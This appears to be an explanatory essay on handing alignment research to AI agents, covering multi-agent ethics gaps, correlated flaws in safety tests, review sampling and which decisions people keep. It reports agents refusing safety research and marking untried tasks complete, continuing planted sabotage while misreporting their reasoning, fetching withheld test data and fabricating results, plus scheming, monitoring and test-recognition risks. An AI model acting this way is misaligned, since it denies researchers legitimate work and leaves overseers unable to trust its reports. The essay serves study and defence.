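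Single agents refused more often, but this explained only about a fifth of the ethics gap in the consultancy. Human raters judged 74 of the proposals without knowing whether a team or a single agent had written them. They gave the teams an average ethics score of 0.38 and the single agents 0.72. The gap was somewhat larger in the model judge's scores, which averaged 0.42 for teams and 0.85 for single agents.

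The transcripts suggest two causes. Agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, did them without considering the whole proposal. When other agents raised ethical concerns, their colleagues ignored the emails and then stopped writing to them. In the loan case, the concerns reached the final proposal only as advice on keeping compliance records to avoid liability. Someone who read only the proposal would not have learned that any agent had objected.

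Review by other agents didn't reliably help. In one run of the news task, the agent writing the evaluation script devised a strategy that maximized misinformation and asked the agent responsible for the ranking engine to approve it. The ranking agent had developed a more balanced algorithm, but it approved the plan without mentioning the conflict. Shen and colleagues also report that simple interventions based on review did not close the gap.

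A newer model did much better on some tasks. The table shows how much lower the teams scored on ethics than a single agent running the same model.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy (ten scenarios) | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| News recommender | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |

On the news task, Opus 4.5 made single agents and teams more ethical by the same amount, so the gap between them didn't change. The study found no consistent gap with two GPT models. One scored low on ethics even when working alone, and the other had trouble formatting emails correctly. Both Claude models are old, so the numbers are a poor guide to the size of the effect today. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) gives a more general reason to test teams separately. It found that interaction between models can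 magnify their biases or create new ones, and that the effect doesn't grow in proportion to group size.

The rule these teams lost was an ethical one, but a research rule could get lost the same way. Suppose the agent managing the warm-chatbot project gives one subagent a ticket to collect more training conversations and another a ticket to improve the test. Unless both tickets say that no prompt may appear in both the training set and the test set, each subagent can do its job well and the test can still end up contaminated. A check-in with either subagent would probably show that it was sincerely trying to do what the researcher wanted.

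## Why do undetected errors matter more in alignment research?

If a contaminated test makes the warm-chatbot team too optimistic, someone will probably discover the mistake later. Users will notice that the chatbot still flatters them, or another team will fail to reproduce the result, and somebody will find the duplicated prompts. Bowkis and colleagues at AISI argued in May 2026 that people can't rely on this kind of correction when deciding whether a powerful new model is safe to deploy. They think agents could produce a convincing safety assessment that is catastrophically wrong, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

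Their paper is an argument and contains no experiments. It concerns a plan that several researchers have proposed, in which today's agents help align the next generation of models, that generation helps align the one after it, and people delegate more of the work each time. Bowkis and colleagues focus on the possibility that the plan fails because honest research leaves people wrongly confident of success. They set aside two other ways it could fail. The agents could be scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective, and sabotage the research. Or nobody could find a way to align the next model, but then people would at least know they had failed.

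### From experiments to a safety assessment

The argument starts with fuzzy tasks, some of which are easy to supervise. For example, people can't say exactly what makes a picture show a bus, but they rarely misjudge whether it does. On other fuzzy tasks, human judgement is systematically flawed, and an agent that learns from people's approval will learn their mistakes too.

Many tasks in alignment research are hard to check because nobody can directly measure whether an advanced model is aligned. Researchers can't give it a real chance to do serious harm and see what happens, so they use proxies such as honesty tests, probes of the model's internal workings and experiments on weaker models. Then they have to judge how well the results apply to the model they care about. Progress in coding is easier to measure because a higher score on a good coding test is close to the goal itself.

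A proxy can give the same result every time and still measure the wrong thing. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Can we safely automate alignment research* gives an example from neuroscience. Published figures for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain signalling molecules include roughly 1 millisecond and roughly 10, and repeating the experiments would probably confirm both. The commenter attributes the difference to a false, unstated assumption about what one of the experiments measures.

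The last step is to combine the evidence into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, is roughly a real example. Its evidence includes experience with earlier models, monitoring of the training process, and capabilities such as keeping secrets. Such an assessment can be wrong because one of the results is wrong or because somebody combined correct results badly.

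For now, people make most of the important judgements, but agents already make small ones within tasks that seem well defined. An agent that searches a new model for bad behaviour decides which behaviours to look for, how to build the test situations, how to read an ambiguous transcript and what to report. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to eventually invent the measures that experiments optimize for, and a flaw in one measure would then affect every experiment that optimizes for it.

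### Why trial and error may not correct the mistake

Scientists in a field have often shared the same mistaken belief. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Physicists corrected the error because they kept testing their ideas, but this works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. In alignment research, people might discover that a safety assessment was overoptimistic by deploying a misaligned model.

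*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026), a note for colleagues at AISI, describes this as a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. Testing a drug in a petri dish is safe but may not show how it affects patients. Giving it to patients does show this, but it may kill them.

Capabilities researchers can often train a model on the results of its actions without risking a catastrophe. A company that wants a model to make money could start it on a virtual trading account and then move it to a real one, where a failure would only lose money. Alignment researchers may not have this option. Nobody can release a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and adjust the training, and it seems unwise to optimize instead for research that looks good to human reviewers.

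How serious this is depends on how well lessons from today's models apply to much more capable ones. One reader of the note was fairly optimistic, because capabilities have improved continuously and companies release models more often, so each model differs less from the last. Smaller steps make each assessment easier but require more assessments. If ten assessments each had a 2% chance of approving a dangerous model, the chance of approving at least one would be about 18%. Dividing the same progress into twenty steps would lower the overall risk only if it cut the risk at each step by more than half.

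The results of most experiments that agents manage today can be checked safely. If the warm-chatbot team wrongly concludes that it has cured sycophancy, it can discover the mistake by trying the chatbot on a few hundred users. Undetected errors matter much more for a claim such as "this model will never use its access to do serious harm", because testing it directly means giving the model that access and seeing whether it does serious harm.

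### Are agents' errors harder to spot than people's?

Human research also contains undetected errors, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why reviewers may miss more of the errors that agents make. They cite good evidence that agents make mistakes, including false mathematical proofs, oversold work and false reports of finished tasks. But they cite no study that compared how many errors reviewers missed in similar work by people and by agents, so the comparison is a prediction. Some of the five reasons have more support than others.

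The volume of research is the best-supported reason. Arcadia Impact's agents made 200 submissions in 16 hours, and Bowkis and colleagues cite a 2012 review of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They also expect people to overlook hidden connections between results when there are very many results. This is plausible, but nobody has shown it yet.

Copies of a model share weights and training data, so they may make the same mistakes, and there is some evidence that agents do. Most of Dietz's eight reviewing subagents missed the same data problem, and Wen and colleagues' agents drifted towards similar ideas. However, neither result shows that agents' errors overlap more than those of people in one field, who also share mistakes, as physicists did about the aether.

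Another reason is optimization pressure. Training on human approval penalizes only the errors that people notice. Suppose an agent makes 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They catch 74 errors and miss 26. If training then removes 72 of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones, reviewers catch only about 9 of the remaining 28 and miss about 19.

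In this example, the research has improved because fewer errors get past review. But reviewers now catch a third of the errors instead of three quarters, and they may conclude from the small number they find that few are left. This mechanism very likely operates to some degree, but the size of its effect in alignment research is unknown.

Agents may also make mistakes that wouldn't occur to a person. In a hypothetical case, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. Bowkis and colleagues also cite research showing that models can recognise their own writing, so a model might notice clues that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for.

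Finally, they suggest that aligning a superintelligence may require arguments that people can't follow at all. That is purely a prediction.

### Three tests with a shared flaw

Suppose a team has three safety tests, each of which misses a dangerous model 10% of the time. If the misses are independent, the probability that all three tests miss the model is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now suppose the tests have a flaw in common. Perhaps a model can sometimes tell that all three are tests and behave well for as long as they last. Say this defeats all three together 5% of the time. For each test still to miss 10% overall, it must miss about 5.3% of the remaining cases. If those other misses are independent, the chance that all three tests miss the model is

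$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.053^3 \approx 0.0501$$

That is about 5%, or fifty times as high as before, although no individual test has become worse.

The difference greatly affects the final assessment. Suppose the team initially put the chance that the model was dangerous at one in five, and that a safe model always passes. Passing one test lowers the risk to 1 in 41. Passing three independent tests lowers it to about 1 in 4,000, but if the tests share the flaw, passing all three lowers it to 1 in 81, so the second and third tests together only halve the risk.

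Adding more tests with the same flaw can't lower the miss rate below 5%. A fourth test of a completely different kind that missed 30% of dangerous models by itself would lower it to 1.5%.

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each suggest the next model is not scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave and that theory is wrong, their conclusions can all be wrong. Some of these connections are obvious, such as two papers using the same technique, but others are hard to find.

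Comparing test results in pairs isn't enough to tell whether the tests fail independently. Suppose three tests each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time, and each pair misses it together 1% of the time, as independence predicts. If the third test also fails whenever the other two do, all three miss the model 1% of the time, ten times the expected 0.1%.

The connections can also change. If a new model learned to influence its own training, for instance, every paper that assumed this was impossible would become unreliable at once. A reader of a summary by Bowkis and colleagues compares this to the models banks used to price bundles of loans before the 2008 financial crisis. Analysts had estimated the correlations in those models from a period when house prices only rose.

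A team can look for shared flaws by running all its tests on models it has deliberately made dangerous. With the numbers above, a team using 20 such models would have a 36% chance of never seeing all three tests fail together. With 100 models, that chance would fall below 1%. But the team would find only flaws that also affect these models, and a more capable model may defeat the tests in a new way.

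### How a manager can mislead with correct results

Bowkis and colleagues count steering a body of research among the fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. An agent acting as project manager does a little of this steering whenever it proposes an experiment, summarises results or ranks them.

Suppose the warm-chatbot team has run twelve experiments. Eight used short factual questions and found less sycophancy, and four used long conversations and found no change. Somebody asks the managing agent for the six strongest results, and all six come from the short questions. Every number is correct and traceable to the right run, but the reader doesn't learn about the long conversations. The reader also sees six successes, when they are closer to one piece of evidence repeated six times.

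The agent's choice of experiments can have the same effect and is harder to notice. If long conversations have rarely produced a clear result, the agent may stop proposing experiments that use them. The agent would then never produce the four disappointing results, and anyone checking the summary against the log would find nothing missing.

Bowkis and colleagues consider asking an agent to select a few key papers, so that people have less evidence to combine. But people would then have to trust the agent's judgement about which papers matter.

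They also propose that an agent write a few new research outputs that capture the findings of the whole body of work. A second agent would read only these and try to predict the original conclusions, and its accuracy would be the score. A team could check a manager's summary in the same way. An agent that had read only the six strongest results would probably guess wrong about the long conversations. This check would still not reveal experiments that nobody ran, and an agent can score well by faithfully reproducing false conclusions.

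Readers of the paper suggested two more practical aids. One reader, who works on verifying AI systems that act in the physical world, proposes listing the situations that matter and measuring how many of them the tests cover. Such a list would show when the project had stopped covering long conversations, but the reader concedes that it doesn't address correlated evidence.

Another reader has been building an interface that displays each piece of work with its hypothesis, a script for repeating it, and any datasets or assumptions it shares with other work. If three lines of research use the same faulty dataset, a person can see that all three are affected. The reader hasn't yet found a version worth switching to. The warm-chatbot team's run log already records the data version, so adding the main assumption to each entry would be an easy first step.

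### How much can careful reviewers do?

One reply to the paper is that people will trust agents' research less. On this view, researchers know that some of it is slop but not which parts, so a million AI-written papers might move their opinions only as much as a few thousand human ones. Lost productivity would then be the main problem, and false confidence a smaller one.

This is probably right about many researchers, but a fixed discount handles shared flaws badly. In the three-test example, a cautious person who assumed that each test independently missed 37% of dangerous models would get the correct figure of about 5%. With ten tests that share the flaw, the same person would calculate 0.005%, but the true figure would still be about 5%. The discount would have to grow with the amount of similar evidence.

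Others are optimistic because checking a result often takes much less work than finding it. When an agent reports that run 14 used the wrong data, a person can confirm it in a minute. However, the LessWrong reader with the neuroscience example points out that a reader can usually verify a model's claim that a paper is missing something, but not a claim that nothing is missing. Similarly, confirming that no other run used the wrong data requires checking every run. Teams will therefore get more from agents by asking for specific faults than by asking for reassurance.

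*9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* also argues that "hard to verify" covers several different problems. One commenter expects agents to take over tasks that are merely expensive to verify much sooner than other hard-to-verify tasks. For example, running 40 seeds to confirm a small effect is expensive, but researchers largely agree on what the result would mean.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith recommends judging both a result and the process that produced it. A detective may believe an alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because the suspect seems unable to invent such a story. If the suspect were a superintelligence, the same alibi would be very weak evidence.

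Judging an AI agent's process means studying how it behaves on tasks that people can grade, and using this to predict how it will behave on tasks that they can't. Researchers could train a model on physics problems of difficulty 1, test it on difficulty 2, and treat the result as evidence about difficulty 3. Tools that show what a model is trying to do would also help. Bowkis and colleagues agree that this is one of the two leading approaches. The other is scalable oversight, in which people use AI help, such as a debate between two models, to judge work that they couldn't judge alone. But they object that nobody can confirm the prediction about difficulty 3 without some way of grading it, and that existing debate methods don't handle correlated evidence.

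Carlsmith is more hopeful about the experiments themselves, because much of alignment research resembles biology or physics, where people have a fairly good record of telling good work from bad, and because experiments on AI models are unusually easy to run. Agents could do a great deal of this research and use it to improve the methods for judging everything else. Carlsmith worries more about conceptual work, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it, and considers building a safety case partly conceptual. The essay also warns that there may be no second try after a badly flawed safety case. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how far good experiments can take us before somebody has to make the final judgement about safety.

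A lab can also give agents only problems with a measurable answer. Anthropic chose the failures in its August study partly because many had public benchmarks, unlike problems such as getting a model to reveal what it knows. This restriction is sensible because a held-out test can then expose a bad method, but people must still decide whether each benchmark represents the failure it is meant to measure. If agents make measurable research very easy, a lab may collect hundreds of results on measurable problems and only a handful on the rest. A safety assessment based on all of them could then look more complete than it is.

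### Do models sabotage safety research?

All of this assumes that the agents aren't deliberately undermining the work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 would do this. In simulations, each model worked as a research assistant inside an AI company and had opportunities to do safety research badly on purpose.

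The researchers found no confirmed case of sabotage. A model judge flagged a few conversations, but people who read a selection of them decided that all were false alarms.

Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 frequently refused to help, and the purpose of the research had the most influence on whether they refused. They objected to making models less inclined to protect themselves or report wrongdoing, to taking part in their own training, and to broad changes they thought needed human approval. Some of these objections are reasonable. But when no user was present, both models also often marked tasks as complete without attempting them. A manager could easily record such a task as a finished experiment.

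Souly and colleagues also encountered two refusals in their own work. In one, a researcher wanted Claude Code to edit transcripts so that models being tested would say they were in real use. Sonnet 4.5 refused until the researcher added a context file explaining why the research was important. The early Opus 4.5 refused even with the file.

UK AISI's April 2026 update, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, covers Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in 297 scenarios. Again, no model spontaneously sabotaged research. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused, so refusals may now be a much smaller problem.

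The results were less reassuring when AISI gave the models a history in which earlier reasoning and actions showed an attempt at sabotage, and checked whether they continued it. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage after a history that included reasoning about it, what it told the user didn't match its own reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. These histories were artificial, but managing agents routinely take over work from earlier sessions and other models.

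These tests are some evidence against spontaneous sabotage, but they can't rule it out. Even if the 297 scenarios were independent trials, finding no cases would only exclude a rate above about 1%, with 95% confidence. All the models in the update could also reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked. Newer models have since come out, but by 23 November AISI had listed no further round of these tests on its blog. It did report in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

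An agent's refusals can distort the evidence even without sabotage, because they remove more experiments on some topics than on others. Suppose a team plans ten experiments on ordinary behaviour, one of which would reveal a problem, and ten on self-preservation, five of which would. The full set would show problems in 6 of 20 experiments, or 30%. If the agent refuses six of the self-preservation experiments, and two of the remaining four reveal a problem, the team sees problems in 3 of 14, or 21%. The team then has the least evidence on the topic with the most problems. It can at least see what is missing if the run log records each refused experiment and the agent's reason.

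## What should human researchers keep doing themselves?

How much work people can safely hand over depends partly on how many of an agent's mistakes they would catch. *Preparing for Automated Alignment*, a blog post about an earlier paper, describes testing this by giving a group of AI safety researchers faulty outputs, or a faulty model, without telling them, and seeing whether they notice. If they miss fairly simple flaws, nobody should expect them to find more complex ones easily.

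The author now thinks this plan mostly doesn't work in its current form, though a similar one might. The post also suggests skipping the experiment and working on remedies, on the assumption that people are bad at finding flaws. In the most similar attempt it mentions, several interpretability teams examined a model that researchers had tampered with. That tests whether people can find a flaw in a model, which is a different skill from finding one in a research record. Bowkis and colleagues propose a trial with records, where one team has an agent hide errors in a set of papers and another team uses agents to help look for them. For now, the best evidence on finding flaws in records comes from other fields.

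### How many errors do people catch?

Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, planted 36 errors in a paper that an agent had written about predicting the effects of protein mutations. They left out errors that a language model had rated easy to find. They then gave eight machine-learning researchers an hour each to find the errors. Four had only the paper and the code, could not use AI, and found one error in total. The other four also had the agent's saved records and an audit agent, which answers questions about the records but can't change them. They found 3.5 errors each on average.

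This is a large improvement, but each of them still missed about 90% of the errors. The same four people had both the AI and the records, so it is also unclear how much each helped. Another test in the study suggests that the records matter a lot. Queen and colleagues gave an AI auditor lists of 50 claims, half of which they had falsified. The auditor's F1 score was 0.965 with the records and 0.268 with only the report. F1 reaches 1 only if the auditor flags every false claim and no true ones.

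People find problems that automatic checks miss. In a METR study reported by LeadDev, maintainers of open-source projects reviewed code changes without knowing who had written them. Depending on the model, they would have rejected between half and two thirds of the AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests. They were strict, and also rejected 32% of human-written changes known to be good. The study doesn't show how many faults they missed.

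Reviewers may also stop checking if they trust the source. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI model as the reviewer. When the model was told that 3% of drafts contained an error, although the true figure was 30%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of them. When told the true figure, it always looked something up and no errors got through. Throughout the experiment, the model corrected the error whenever it opened a line that exposed it. People may behave differently, but a team can guard against this with little effort by requiring reviewers to open the log entry behind each main number.

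AI reviewers miss errors too, and each misses different ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that no system found were all places where Litvak had deleted information. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so it is unclear how much time a person would need to pick out the 93 real errors from everything the systems flagged.

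A managing agent's summaries also often leave out important information. A fixed form helps because an empty field for "seeds planned but not reported" is much easier to notice than a missing sentence.

### What does it cost to review 200 submissions?

At 15 minutes each, reading the 200 submissions from one of Arcadia Impact's runs would take 50 hours. Suppose that 5 of the 200 are tainted, for example by leaked test data, and that a reader recognises a tainted submission on opening it. If the reader picks 20 at random, the chance of finding at least one of the five is

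$$1 - \frac{180 \times 179 \times 178 \times 177 \times 176}{200 \times 199 \times 198 \times 197 \times 196} \approx 0.41$$

To raise the chance of finding at least one tainted submission to 95%, the reader would have to open 90 submissions, which takes 22.5 hours. If the reader recognises only half of the tainted submissions, the chance of finding one in a sample of 20 is 23%.

Reading only the ten best submissions takes 2.5 hours. If tainted submissions are no more likely than others to score well, the chance of finding one is about 23%. Cheating is usually meant to raise the score, so the real chance may be higher, though only one of the 39 cheating methods in Anthropic's August study reached the top three. Reading only the top submissions also misses errors that lower scores. If a scoring bug keeps a good method out of the top ten, nobody will review it and find the bug.

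A monitor can direct the reader to suspicious submissions. *To Err Is Human* (2025) evaluates an AI checker on published AI papers. The checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes, and people confirmed 83% of the mistakes it reported in a separate set of 60 papers. But those 60 papers had more than four confirmed mistakes each. False alarms will probably make up a much larger share of the flags when only 5 submissions in 200 are tainted. If the monitor catches 60% of the tainted submissions and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones, it will flag about 13 submissions, of which three are tainted.

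| What the reader opens | Hours | Chance of finding at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 50 | 100% |
| 20 at random | 5 | 41% |
| The ten best | 2.5 | 23%, or more if cheating raises scores |
| About 13 that the monitor flags | 3.2 | 60% to 99% |

The monitor's 99% chance of catching at least one tainted submission is correct only if it catches or misses each one independently. If all five use the same trick, it may catch all of them or none, in which case the chance falls to 60%. A random sample doesn't have this weakness, and it gives a rough estimate of how common the problem is. A reader who finds nothing wrong in 20 randomly chosen submissions still can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that 26 of the 200 are tainted.

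Combining the three methods is probably the best plan. Reading the ten best submissions, the 13 that the monitor flagged and ten others chosen at random would take a little over eight hours, about a sixth of the time a full review would take.

### Seven decisions to keep

Review will miss many errors, so people should also keep making the decisions that prevent the most damaging ones. Seven of these decisions take little time compared with running the experiments.

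People should choose the question and the measure, so that a flawed measure doesn't misdirect the whole project. People chose the benchmarks in Anthropic's August study, although Anthropic wrote of it that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". Chen and colleagues note that benchmarks need updating as models improve and the tasks become too easy. In the warm-chatbot project, a person should decide whether short factual questions are an acceptable test of sycophancy.

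Human researchers should set the number of seeds and the stopping rule before the first run, so that the agent can't keep rerunning an experiment until it gets a lucky result. The stopping rule matters even if the agent reports every seed. Suppose it tests a useless method after 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 seeds, and stops as soon as the difference from the baseline is significant at the 5% level. The chance of a false success is then about 14%, because each of the five tests is another chance for a false positive.

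A person should keep the final test from the agent and use it only once, so that the agent can't tune its method to it. Keeping the file out of the agent's folder may not be enough. Queen and colleagues fixed their test data in advance and withheld it, but their agent downloaded test data from the internet. An audit agent found the round in which this happened, and the researchers blocked the source and resumed from an earlier version. They also had to exclude a competing system, Kosmos, from the comparison because it had retrieved the benchmark's labels and scores. If the test is public, a team has to cut off the agent's internet access or write new questions.

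Reading raw outputs catches errors that checking a paper's numbers against the log would miss. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic run that compared eight ways of choosing between models and got zero for all of them. The software that checks a paper's numbers against the log accepted the paper, because the zeros were real measurements. *On ML Experiments*, one researcher's account of working with Claude Code, describes an agent that was supposed to have a language model write realistic search queries for films. Instead, the agent generated queries consisting of "What movie is" followed by the title, and it didn't investigate when accuracy exceeded 99%.

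Anyone who had read ten of those queries would have seen the problem. In the invented log entry for the warm chatbot, the scoring script mishandled 100 of 1,000 answers. A person who read 30 answers chosen at random would have had a 96% chance of seeing at least one mishandled answer. Reading a small random sample is a good way to find common faults but a poor way to find rare ones.

An agent can propose excluding data, but a person should approve each exclusion, so that the agent doesn't drop a seed because its score was inconvenient. It helps if the person decides without seeing which way the exclusion moves the result. For the warm chatbot, the agent could report that 100 answers were too long for the judge and withhold the score until someone has decided whether to rescore or exclude them.

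Changes to the rules need approval for a similar reason. *Pando* (2026) describes an agent that, during 25.5 hours of interpretability work, proposed changing the inputs to the model it was studying. A person had to explain that the rules forbade this. The agent had asked first, so nothing went wrong, but an agent that can edit the rules or decide what they mean has no need to ask.

Finally, people should write the main claims, because agents tend to overstate novelty and drop caveats. Queen and colleagues found that their agent often ran many statistical tests and emphasised the results that passed strict filters. Whoever writes the claim therefore needs to know how many tests the agent ran. Software can still fill in the tables, and an agent can draft the methods section.

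### Less direction or more checkpoints?

Some results suggest that people should interfere less. Wen and colleagues' agents did better without a fixed workflow. None of the 22 human inputs to the *Pando* agent directed it to any of its nine breakthroughs. The most useful input came when progress had stalled and was a suggestion to try radical approaches, but the agent came up with the successful approach itself. In *PaperClaw* (2026), a fully automatic paper and a human-guided one on a different topic both scored 7.0. Another automatic draft, which had stalled before producing any results, scored 3.0, so guidance may mostly help the weakest runs.

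Other results support more human involvement, at least at certain points. Liu and colleagues had their system write papers on the same ten topics at seven levels of human involvement, and counted a paper as accepted if it scored at least 5 out of 10. The table shows five of these levels. The average scores exclude topics where the system produced no valid paper.

| When people stepped in | Average score | Papers accepted, out of ten topics |
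|---|---|---|
| Never | 4.03 | 2 |
| At three fixed checkpoints | 5.03 | 5 |
| At six important decisions | 7.27 | 7 |
| At the end of every phase | 4.86 | 3 |
| At every stage | 5.19 | 5 |

Approving every stage did no better than three checkpoints, probably because most approvals were routine and added no information. With only ten topics, the difference between five and seven accepted papers could easily be chance. Helping only before the experiments led to three accepted papers, as did helping only after them. Early help made the plans feasible but didn't stop the papers from overclaiming, and late help couldn't supply missing results.

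The content of the advice also matters. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, agents built benchmarks meant to be hard for other models. Detailed human feedback on the agents' proposals lowered the other models' scores by 28 to 46.5 points in all six comparisons. General feedback lowered them by at most 13.8 points on one benchmark and had almost no effect on the other.

Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate how well the final method or paper scores from whether we can trust the record behind it. The case for less direction rests on the scores. Many checkpoints are there to make sure that the result is what the paper claims, and this can lower the score. Liu and colleagues showed this by removing the software that checks a paper's numbers against the log. The number of accepted papers rose from three to five out of ten, but three of those five contained numbers that no run had produced.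 Judged only by the acceptance rate, the check would have looked harmful.

The distinction isn't perfect, since Liu and colleagues' case for six human decisions is also based on scores. But it suggests that a sensible policy is to let an agent choose what to try next and in what order, while keeping strict rules on what counts as a result. The rule that the *Pando* agent nearly broke didn't govern which ideas it pursued, and enforcing the rule took one message.

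### Two arrangements

The table shows one arrangement for a person working alone with a coding agent and one for a lab team with several agents. Both combine safeguards that have worked separately, but nobody has tested either as a whole.

| | One researcher | Lab team |
|---|---|---|
| Who may write to the log | The script that launches runs records settings and results. The agent can only add notes. | A separate service records settings and results. Agents and people can only add notes. |
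| Who sees the final test | The researcher, who keeps it on another machine and runs it once. | A colleague outside the project, who runs it once and returns the scores. |
| What triggers a human review | An exclusion, a rule change, a surprisingly good result, identical results from different methods, or a new baseline. | The same events, plus a flag from the monitor, a low check-in score or a refused task. |

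The lone researcher begins by writing a brief and a list of rules that the agent can read but not edit. Safdar and Saadeldin's documents are a good model. Their brief gave the scientific question, the design constraints and the computing budget. A separate template set out the steps for each experiment and what the agent must never do. For every hypothesis, the agent also had to cite an earlier result or say that the hypothesis was its own guess.

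"Surprisingly good" needs a numerical threshold, or the researcher will interpret it in whatever way is convenient at the time. One option is a gain more than twice the one predicted in the log. *On ML Experiments* recommends a detailed specification that also sets how far the agent may go before a person checks its work, and expects that getting the agent to stop there will be difficult. It is safer to have the launch script block new runs until the researcher has signed off.

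If the agent completes 40 runs in a week, the researcher could read the best-performing run, the three or so that a monitor flags, and five others chosen at random. That takes a little over two hours. The main weakness is that the person who wants the project to succeed also controls the final test. Writing the claim before running the test, with blanks for the numbers, reduces the temptation to reinterpret the result.

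A lab team can have the managing agent propose experiments and assign them to other agents, while a monitor built on a different company's model reads the code. A person then settles any disagreement between the monitor and the manager. Team members should take weekly turns reviewing the ten best submissions, the flagged ones and the randomly selected ones, so that more than one person knows what the raw data looks like.

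The log should also include people's decisions. *MatHarness* (2026), a system for materials research, records each human intervention by type, such as a change of goal, a ban on a method or a decision to stop, so a later reader can see which conclusions depended on a person's choice. A list of interventions can also show what nobody checked. *Autonomous Research Project Management as an Agent Skill* (2026) lists four human interventions during its research loop, none of them a check of the data. They were the initial brief, a request for a more significant result, a clarification of the page limit and comments on the draft.

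A lab team can also run a small version of the blind test. Once a month, someone adds a few known faults to copies of real submissions and puts the copies in the review queue. The faults should include omissions. If reviewers catch only three out of ten faults, the team knows that passing review is weak evidence that a submission is sound, and it can change how it reviews. Someone must remove the altered copies afterwards to keep them out of the research record.

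### Do researchers lose the skill to check?

People often check an agent's work against what they already know about the data. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (2026) watched ten scientists use Claude Science on their own tissue images. Eight had trouble following the agent while it worked, but all ten could go back to the images, and they used their knowledge of the tissue to judge whether a result made sense. A researcher who has never handled the data can't do this as well.

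*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that long use of agents wears down the abilities people need to oversee them. The best-known field evidence comes from a study of colonoscopies. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), experienced doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI assistance and in 22.4% afterwards. This is weak evidence that the doctors lost skill, because the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect this rate, the study covered only 19 doctors, and other measures of their performance didn't fall significantly.

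In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help on request, then alone again. Those who had asked for help did worse once it was gone, and people asked more often when help was cheaper. Participants chose when to ask, so some of the difference may come from who asked rather than from the help itself. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study in which people with access to generative AI were worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging, especially if they used it passively. Researchers need to be able to read code and debug to find silent errors in an agent's experiments.

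*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews the research and finds that AI's effects on people's ability to work without it range from clearly negative to clearly positive. The difference seems to depend on whether the person or the AI does the thinking, though according to the review, this isn't established. None of the studies followed alignment researchers, so nobody knows how quickly they would lose the relevant skills.

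The risk is probably greatest for people who start their careers with agents and never run an experiment themselves. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends that students keep running experiments and reproducing known results by hand, even when a model has predicted the outcome. *On ML Experiments* found that writing the code with an AI's help, one function at a time, gave the researcher the best understanding but was the slowest way to work.

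A team could do a small part of each project without agents. In the warm-chatbot project, a new member could build the first baseline and label 50 answers by hand before seeing the model judge's verdicts. Comparing the labels with the verdicts would show whether the team can trust the judge, and the new member would learn what a sycophantic answer looks like.
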